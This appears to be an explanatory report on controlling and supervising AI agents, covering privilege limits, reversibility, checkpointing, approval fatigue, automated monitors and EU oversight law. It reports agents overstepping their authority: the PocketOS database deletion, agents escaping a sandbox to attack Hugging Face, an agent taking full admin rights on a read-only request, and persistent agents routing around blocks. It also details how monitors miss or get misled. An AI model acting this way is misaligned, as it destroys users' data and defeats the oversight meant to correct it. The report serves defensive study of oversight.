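Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents can be trusted with that choice. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, an agent could choose between three narrow tools and three broad ones, all able to do the job. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, but more often after narrow tools had failed. It chose a broad tool first in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.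 The failures were temporary faults, such as connection errors, unrelated to access. A company that doesn't want an agent to use a broad tool should therefore withhold it.

Isolation cuts the agent off from anything it could harm. The cloud agent could rehearse its deletions on a copy of the company's account, so that an unwanted sub-goal or a burst of fast actions wouldn't affect the real one. But isolation doesn't correct errors. If the agent misreads a label in the copy, the mistake will reach the real account when the company carries out the plan. Few useful environments are also completely sealed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a service they needed to install software.

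A budget limits the total an agent may do or spend, while a rate limit caps how much it may do in an hour. Suppose the agent starts deleting the wrong volumes at 2 a.m. and somebody stops it at 9:35. With a rate limit of ten deletions an hour, it deletes about 76 volumes. With a budget of 20 deletions for the weekend, it deletes 20, even if nobody looks until Monday.

Both limits address agents acting too fast, and they contain any unwanted sub-goal or spreading error that needs many actions to cause damage. Neither helps if the first deletion is the harmful one. Both also need to count in a sensible unit, because one command can delete a thousand files. A spending limit would be useless here, because the cloud agent's harmful actions reduce spending.

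Delayed execution holds an action for a set time, during which people can cancel it. This can help with all three failures if the hold is longer than the supervision delay. Railway, the provider in the PocketOS case, now holds deletions for 48 hours. But a deletion that an agent orders at 6 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the staff return. A 72-hour hold would give them Monday to cancel it. Even then, a silent error may survive, because an engineer who reads the same misleading label may agree with the agent.

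An automatic halt stops the agent when some measurement crosses a threshold, even if nobody yet knows why. For example, if the harness counts denied requests and ends the run after the third, a persistent agent has less chance to find a way around the restriction. Halts can also catch an agent that is acting too fast. They do little about silent errors, since an agent that has misread one label could delete a database without crossing any threshold.

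### How markets limit automated trading

Stock markets have used such limits for much longer, and tightened them after the Flash Crash of 2010 and Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

In June 2010, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they started to replace these breakers, which acted after an extreme trade, with a system called limit up-limit down. It prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses. A separate breaker halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

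Pre-trade risk checks apply to a single firm's orders. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to reject any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that appear to be errors. The rule was already in force when Knight's system failed in 2012, and Knight became the SEC's first case under it. Knight's losses showed that a firm could still have a limit on paper that didn't block any orders.

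After Knight, regulators and exchanges paid more attention to kill switches, which let a firm or an exchange cancel outstanding orders at once. Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have one.

A company could copy all three controls. A program between the agent and the cloud provider could compare each deletion with the remaining budget, as a pre-trade check does. A sudden rise in deletions could trigger a pause, and one command could revoke the agent's credentials everywhere.

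The comparison fails mainly because trading venues share the same rules, so a pause in trading a share applies to everyone who wants to trade it. An agent may be able to reach the same data through a website, a programming interface or another agent, so a limit on one route leaves the others open. The company also has no single number, like a price, to trigger the pause.

### What "reversible" means

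*POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This definition omits who can take those actions, how much effort and money they require, and how long they remain possible. For supervision, an action is reversible to the extent that the principal can restore the earlier state before a deadline, with an acceptable amount of effort and money.

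Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. The principal can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

When an action cannot be undone exactly, the principal may still be able to compensate for it by reaching an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost. Waghmare and Sufi class an action as irreversible if nobody can recall it or compensate for it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it is possible but prohibitively costly. The table applies these ideas to four actions.

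| Action | What the company can restore | Cost | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Nothing, once somebody has read it | A correction, plus whatever the reader does | Before it leaves the company |
| Deleting a volume that has a daily backup | The data as of the last backup | Up to 24 hours of changes, plus the interruption | When the backup expires |
| Publishing a password | Control of the account, but not secrecy | Replacing the password everywhere | Before somebody uses it |
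| Buying shares | The original number of shares, but not the original price | The price change, plus fees | None, but the cost is unpredictable |

The email does not meet the third condition. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberate delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later, so only protections applied before sending are effective.

Deleting a volume is harder to reverse than it seems, because a daily backup isn't a complete record of the earlier state and the customer may not be able to use the copy. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway keeps off-site backups in case of disasters. But PocketOS couldn't restore its deleted data without Railway's help.

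Whether lost data can be recovered also depends on how it was lost. In May 2026, after Railway had extended its 48-hour window, a customer called muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a live database volume. According to the reply, the window covers deleting a volume but not wiping it.

If an agent publishes a password, the company can change it so that the published copy no longer works, but this can't undo what somebody has already done with it. There is no similar fix for a customer's published medical record. A company can compensate for a mistaken trade if the possible loss is bounded. For example, if an agent buys 1,000 shares at $50 by mistake and the company sells them at $49, the company loses $1,000 plus fees. A very large position is harder to reverse because selling it pushes the price down.

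Restoring an earlier state can destroy work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit themselves, and then restored the original file. This erased the later edit in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left the decision to a person when both edits changed the same line.

The same action can also be reversible on one system and not on another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text, reopening the tabs recovered plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered formatted text.

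Undoing an action usually requires preparation before the action is taken. *CoAgent* (2026) divides each tool into three parts: one saves whatever the undo will need, one carries out the action, and one reverses it. If the action deletes a database, for instance, the first part saves the database's structure and rows beforehand. Some actions, such as sending external mail or making a payment, cannot be reversed. The system blocks these until every agent ahead in the queue has committed its work, so that no other agent's change can force an undo.

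*Parallax* (2026) similarly saves a copy before any destructive action and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system. These precautions are uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds it even rarer for external effects such as payments.

Irreversible tools may be common. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register covers 536 tools that agents can use. It classes 203 of them as able to change something, and 115 of those (57%) as irreversible. These labels are uncertain, because one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance and agreed with only 75. When he disagreed, he usually put the tool in a more serious class.

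### How often to check

At a checkpoint, a person or a program verifies the agent's work and saves it. If a check finds an error, the agent returns to the previous checkpoint and redoes everything since. More frequent checks take more time but leave less work to redo after an error.

Suppose a check takes time *c*, the agent works for time *T* between checks, and silent errors arrive on average once in every *M* of working time. The overhead, as a share of useful work, has two parts:

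1. Each interval needs one check, which adds *c*/*T*.
2. If *T* is much shorter than *M*, the chance of an error in an interval is about *T*/*M*. An error costs the whole interval, so the average loss per interval is *T* × *T*/*M*, or *T*/*M* for each unit of work.

The total is therefore

overhead = *c*/*T* + *T*/*M*

Its slope is −*c*/*T*² + 1/*M*, which is zero when *T* = √(*cM*). If a check takes 5 minutes and errors occur every 4 hours (240 minutes), the best interval is √1,200, or about 35 minutes.

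| Interval | Checking | Redoing | Total | Total, allowing for repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 4% | 54% | 56% |
| 20 minutes | 25% | 8% | 33% | 36% |
| 35 minutes | 14% | 15% | 29% | 32% |
| 60 minutes | 8% | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| 120 minutes | 4% | 50% | 54% | 72% |

The last column uses an exact formula from *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), converted from steps to minutes. The formula accounts for the chance that the agent makes another mistake while redoing the work, which lowers the best interval slightly, to 32 minutes.

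Engineers who protect long computations against crashes often use a similar formula by J. W. Young, √(2*cM*), which would give 49 minutes here. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) explains that the 2 is there because a crash is detected immediately, so on average only half an interval of work is lost. A silent error isn't detected until the next check, so the full interval is lost.

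A company will rarely know *M* precisely, but the best interval depends on its square root, so a poor estimate has a limited effect. If errors arrive every hour, four times as often as expected, the best interval is 17 minutes, but keeping the 35-minute interval raises the overhead by only a quarter.

Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra with a chain of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and a check cost 0.87 times as much as a step. With those values, the formula gave a best interval of about 3.8 steps between checks. On 100 new chains, checking every four steps was the cheapest policy that met the reliability target, and one chain failed. Without checks, 49 of 100 chains in a separate set failed. The task was unusually easy to check, because a program could combine several steps into a single calculation.

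One of the formula's three assumptions is a constant hazard rate, which the evidence on long tasks neither establishes nor rules out. If errors cluster around certain events, checks should be concentrated there. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks every three, five or seven steps with checks triggered by signs of trouble. The fixed schedule cost more on both benchmarks and was notably less accurate on one.

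The formula also assumes that a check always finds the error. An agent that makes an error every four hours on average makes about six in 24 hours of work. If each check misses one error in ten, there is a 45% chance that at least one gets through and the next checkpoint saves it as verified work.

Keeping several older copies helps only if the error is detected before they expire. Aupy and colleagues describe a large computer that keeps its last three checkpoints and detects errors after about 18 minutes on average. When saving takes ten minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is about 100 minutes, and the risk of having no clean copy at some point in ten days of work is 1 in 2,617. Making saving and recovery ten times faster shortens the best interval to under 35 minutes but raises that risk to one in two. The three copies then cover a much shorter period, so an error can go undetected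 until every clean copy has been replaced.

Aupy and colleagues propose verifying the work immediately before saving it. If that isn't possible, the company can save less often. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) finds that when noticing an error takes longer than the usual interval, the best interval is slightly longer than the time it takes to notice, so that at most one save can fall between an error and its discovery. Backups, too, may all contain an error by the time someone finds it. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, so a company with only daily backups that finds a corrupted record after a week has no clean copy left.

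The third assumption is that redoing the work wastes only time, which isn't true if the agent has sent an email. The harness can hold every irreversible action until the next check has passed. With 35 minutes between checks, each of these actions would wait about 17 minutes on average, plus the time the check takes.

### When separate limits fail together

Suppose the company lets the cloud agent change storage settings and delete up to 20 volumes. The company holds deletions for 48 hours and keeps backups for six days. On Friday evening the agent cuts the backup period to one day, which saves money. Then it deletes 20 volumes. By Sunday evening the backups have expired and the deletions are final, although the agent has stayed within every limit. The company relied on the backups to make deletions safe, but it let the agent change the backup period like any other storage setting.

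Several limits can also fail together from a single cause. If three limits each fail in 1% of tasks, independently, all three fail together once in a million tasks. But if a wrong label causes the permission rule, the automatic halt and the engineer's review of the queue all to fail in one task out of a thousand, they fail together at least a thousand times as often. Adding a fourth limit that relies on the same label would not prevent these failures.

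Permissions that are safe for each agent alone may not be safe for a group, a problem that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies. One agent might be allowed to read customer records but not send email, while another can send email but not read the records. If they share notes, the second agent can email the records to an outsider. Limits applied to each action separately would not catch this.

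Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that takes an agent's earlier actions into account. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats messages to unapproved destinations as irreversible and pauses for permission. They applied it to recorded runs that included 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29 actions, while a rule that pauses only when an agent changes something would have paused 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 only because it treats reading a web page as a possible way to leak data.

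Interacting limits have caused trouble in markets as well. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges automatically paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Each pause followed the rules, but together they made it harder for traders to value a fund when some of the shares it held were paused.

A company can examine all the limits on its own agents, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. For example, the company's 20-deletion budget doesn't apply to a supplier's agent that deletes volumes at the company's request.

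### What limits cost in useful work

Every limit blocks or delays some good actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge access controls by wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. With checks every 35 minutes, 24 hours of useful work takes about 32 hours. A 48-hour hold on deletions adds two days of storage charges, and the company misses its Monday deadline if the savings count only once the data is deleted.

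Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's guard would have triggered 1,904 permission requests, about 1.6 per run. The simpler rule of requiring permission for every change would have triggered 1,895. Requiring it only for the most severe actions would have cut the number to 1,087, but caught 9 of the 29 attacks. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and recordings can't show how an agent would have behaved after a refusal.

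A refusal may also prompt a persistent agent to look for another route, and tighter access makes more tasks impossible. A company that narrows an agent's access should therefore remove the broader routes at the same time, and let the agent report that it lacks the access to finish the job.

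## Human approval and automated monitoring

Making an agent wait for permission protects the company only if whoever reviews the request can tell a good action from a bad one. People who review many requests tend to approve dangerous ones along with the rest. Software can review them instead, but it also lets some harmful actions through and raises false alarms.

A supervisor can check an agent's work before it acts, during the run or afterwards:

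| Check | What it catches | What it tends to miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A single harmful action, even an irreversible one | Harm that builds up over several ordinary actions | A delay and a decision for every request |
| Watching during a run | Repeated mistakes, drift, odd sequences of actions | One quick, irreversible action | Constant attention, or computing power for a monitor |
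| Review afterwards | Silent errors, if somebody compares the work with other records | The chance to prevent irreversible harm | Reading time, plus any work the agent has to redo |

In the cloud example, someone watching the run might notice that the agent has gone from deleting test volumes to deleting everything old. An engineer who compares the deleted volumes with the company's customer list on Monday would discover the misread label.

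### How people answer an agent's requests

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", an automated check, the default instead for individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic made the change because users approved 97% of the requests, and it suspects that many of them were clicking by reflex. After approving many requests, people stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

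Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are fatigued. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of actions. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, but some of those rejections reflect a preference for a different approach, so the figure doesn't show how well users spot danger.

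Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

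Anthropic makes the automated check and published these results to explain why it was changing the default. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so engineers working on their own company's database might do better. The decline within sessions is harder to explain by low stakes, since the testers had equally little at stake throughout. However, the testers who saw 50 requests may have been the ones who worked and clicked fastest.

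Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Users may have preferred manual approval for riskier work, which alone could explain the difference.

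Many users had already stopped checking most commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt more, so they seem to be watching the agent instead of approving each action.

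A company could instead require approval only for the actions that matter most. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the same study found that about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If an agent requested approval only for irreversible actions, it would make about eight requests per 1,000 tool calls. An engineer could review eight requests properly, provided that the harness can identify which actions are irreversible.

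### Why attention fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But a system that usually runs smoothly gives its operators few chances to practise their skills or keep track of what it is doing, as *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts. More reliable automation therefore leaves people less prepared for the rare and difficult moments when they have to take over.

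Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, no person can confirm in real time that each decision is right. An operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. An engineer approving the cloud agent's weekend plan in 15 minutes is in the same position.

Watching for rare problems is no easier than approving requests. In experiments between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock for rare, irregular signals, and found that they began to miss far more of them within the first half hour. His subjects mostly waited, while Claude Code's users answered one request after another, but both groups had to notice a rare signal when they could safely ignore nearly everything else.

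Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a 1999 flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues found that people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems that the aid failed to report, compared with 3% for people without an aid.

A supervisor can trust both the agent and the monitor too much. An engineer who reads the request "delete 12 expired test volumes" will probably consider whether the company still needs expired test volumes. She is less likely to check whether these 12 are expired test volumes, and the agent may have misidentified them. If she knows that a monitor has already cleared the request, Skitka's result suggests that she will check even less carefully.

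### What happened to code review

Programmers usually review one another's changes before adding them to a shared body of code. A proposed change is called a pull request, and accepting it is called merging. Companies keep records of pull requests for years, and these records show how human review changes as agents produce more work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and it reached that goal ten months later. By then it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

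| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The number of pull requests had more than tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. These figures imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but that roughly nine times as many went through without any human review.

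Merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also note that a merge rate means little once reviewers have become more lenient, and that neither measure captures undiscovered defects, incidents, or code that is hard to maintain. The company may have dropped only reviews that caught few problems, or its problems may not have surfaced yet.

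Reviewers did scrutinize AI's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those attributed to AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. They were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. The shortage of reviewers' time seems to have affected all the code, whether or not AI wrote it.

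Changes in individual reviewers' habits may add to the problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second. When the researchers sorted the 11,429 reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, approval was 14.5 percentage points higher in the most experienced group than in the least experienced, and reviewers left 22% fewer comments on the code.

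Those reviewers may have learned that agents' code was usually good, become overloaded, or stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour the last explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Approval of human programmers' code on the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable.

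The effect was also modest. Approval rose by an average of about a quarter of the standard deviation between reviewers, and 28% of reviewers became less approving. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of comments and suggests the shift may be too small to show up there. The comments had a median length of 11 words, so there was little text to analyse.

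Other records differ on whether people neglect agents' code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without an explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than people's did. A larger comparison, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covers 224 organisations and may help explain the disagreement. People reviewed pull requests with signs of AI use less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. This suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for most of the gap, which would again make volume the main problem.

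### What a monitor can read

A monitor can examine an agent's actions one at a time, a whole sequence of actions, or the agent's written reasoning.

Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent read files and edit its own project freely, but sends riskier actions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one before it takes effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic wanted the classifier to judge what the agent does without being swayed by the agent's account of why its actions are safe. In tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at recognising overreach.

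In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the role didn't match the request, a check that doesn't depend on why the agent overreached. But tool results are hidden from the classifier, so it can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up.

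Some harm is visible only across several actions, as when the cloud agent shortened the backup period before deleting volumes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines the record and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false.

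OpenAI built this monitor after pausing internal use of a model designed to work for very long periods. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI has not given a detection rate or false alarm rate, so outsiders can't compare this monitor with Anthropic's. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

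Reading an agent's reasoning could reveal an unwanted sub-goal before the agent acts on it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to training runs and tests of its most advanced models. The monitoring had previously concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, and it might have detected the attack if it had covered those runs. Reasoning is less useful for finding silent errors. If an agent misreads a label and believes it is deleting test data, its reasoning will say so, and the later steps will be consistent with that mistake.

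### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions:

1. 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
2. 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.
3. The monitor therefore raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are right. That is 0.9%, or about one in a hundred.

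In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is right is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table shows results for other monitors. Its last two rows use error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode, which has two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reasons about what the filter flagged. The share of harmful actions is still an assumption.

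| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Time to read every alarm, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% | 168 hours |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 18 hours |
| Auto mode, fast filter alone | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% | 1,418 hours |
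| Auto mode, both stages | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% | 68 hours |

The share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false alarm rate and barely on how many harmful actions are caught. But reducing false alarms usually means missing more harmful actions. Anthropic's slower check reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, while the share of harmful actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases of overreach, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

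In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The difficulty of working out what an instruction implies also makes unspecified sub-goals hard to define.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of auto mode on 128 scenarios of varying ambiguity. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and wrongly stopped 19.8% of the others. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% for the types of action the classifier is supposed to check. These scenarios are much harder than ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but it shows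 that a monitor's error rate depends heavily on how clear the instructions are.

A company can also make alarms more reliable by choosing what to monitor. Suppose all the harmful actions in the example were irreversible, and that 0.8% of all actions were irreversible. The monitor would then need to check only 8,000 of the million actions. It would catch the same 95 harmful ones and raise about 79 false alarms, so more than half its alarms would be correct. In practice, checking only irreversible actions would miss some harm from reversible ones, including early mistakes that later work depends on.

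Partnership on AI proposes a similar way of deciding where monitoring is most necessary, based on how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. The cloud agent needs strong monitoring by all three criteria if it can delete live data. Partnership on AI recommends layering checks before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single check catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

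### From an alarm to a stop

Reading alarms can tire a person as much as approving requests. If the reader in the first example recognised a real alarm only 5% of the time, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, she would stop about five of the 95 harmful actions the monitor flagged. A monitor is therefore safer if it blocks suspicious actions first and lets a person release them, at least when a delay does little harm.

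Auto mode goes further and seldom involves a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue. The user is alerted after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate 20 false blocks. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them than if each one interrupted somebody. But a persistent agent may treat a block as an obstacle to get around.

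Other systems pass difficult cases up through several levels. *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, a 2025 design for medical AI, arranges AI agents like a clinic's nurses, physicians and specialists. If a second monitor checked the alarms in the first example, confirming 95% of the real ones and dismissing 95% of the false ones, a person would receive about 590 alarms instead of 10,094, and 15% of them would be real. But the number of harmful actions missed would double, from 5 to 10, because the second monitor would dismiss some real alarms and couldn't catch the actions that the first one missed.

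OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. The most severe alarms page somebody at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

The pausing rule addresses a weakness in the company's earlier response, when staff saw an alert in June 2026 and let the run continue. Staff no longer need to prove that something is wrong before they stop a run. They could still take an hour to stop it, which would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack but far too slow to prevent the nine-second PocketOS deletion.

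### Blind spots in common

An agent and its monitor can fail together if they rely on the same label, just as limits can. Suppose the cloud agent misreads the labels on one volume in a hundred, and a monitor with its own source of information catches nine in ten of these errors. The monitor then misses an error on one volume in a thousand. If it relies on the same misleading label and catches only two in ten, it misses errors on eight volumes in a thousand.

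When the agent and the monitor are similar models, text that misleads one could easily mislead the other. Auto mode's classifier, for example, originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and checked other Claude models. Chen and colleagues raise a related concern about developing agents for long tasks. Researchers may train and evaluate an agent using signals that rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If an assumption is wrong, the agent can learn the mistake and still pass the evaluation.

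People and monitors can also miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers blocked 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed and 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. Using both checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

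Giving a monitor separate information can help more than adding a second judgment. Anthropic improved its classifier partly by giving it facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A monitor for the cloud agent could check when a volume was last written to. A volume that recorded a customer's order a minute ago isn't abandoned test data, even if it is labeled that way.

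### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in areas such as hiring. A tool for cutting a cloud bill would probably fall outside it, while an agent that screens job applicants would probably fall inside. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

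- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). These duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, under an amendment reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

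Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It requires confirmation of individual results only when a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data. Two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The law also allows developers to build oversight measures into the system, so a monitor that pauses an agent and alerts a competent person could form part of compliance, even if the agent acts too fast for that person to follow.

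Suppose an agent screens 5,000 job applications overnight. A reviewer who spent a minute on each decision would need 83 hours, so she can't approve them all by morning. She can instead check a sample and the cases that a monitor has flagged, and overturn decisions if the agent hasn't sent any rejections yet. Once a candidate has read a rejection and accepted another job, the reviewer can't reverse the effect. People can therefore oversee an agent without slowing it down when its actions can be undone, but the agent has to wait for someone to check irreversible actions before it takes them.

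It is less clear what would make such oversight effective. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act requires a system's provider to enable awareness of automation bias, and that it divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness alone may not help much, since a warning doesn't reduce the number of requests a reviewer has to answer. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and argued, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, that such oversight mainly creates compliance on paper.

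*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to check whether a system meets Article 14. For agents, a company could repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own staff by occasionally showing them a harmless copy of a dangerous request, and could also time how long they take to stop a running agent and leave its work in a safe state. If the staff let through 95% of the planted requests, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, it would be hard to call their oversight effective.
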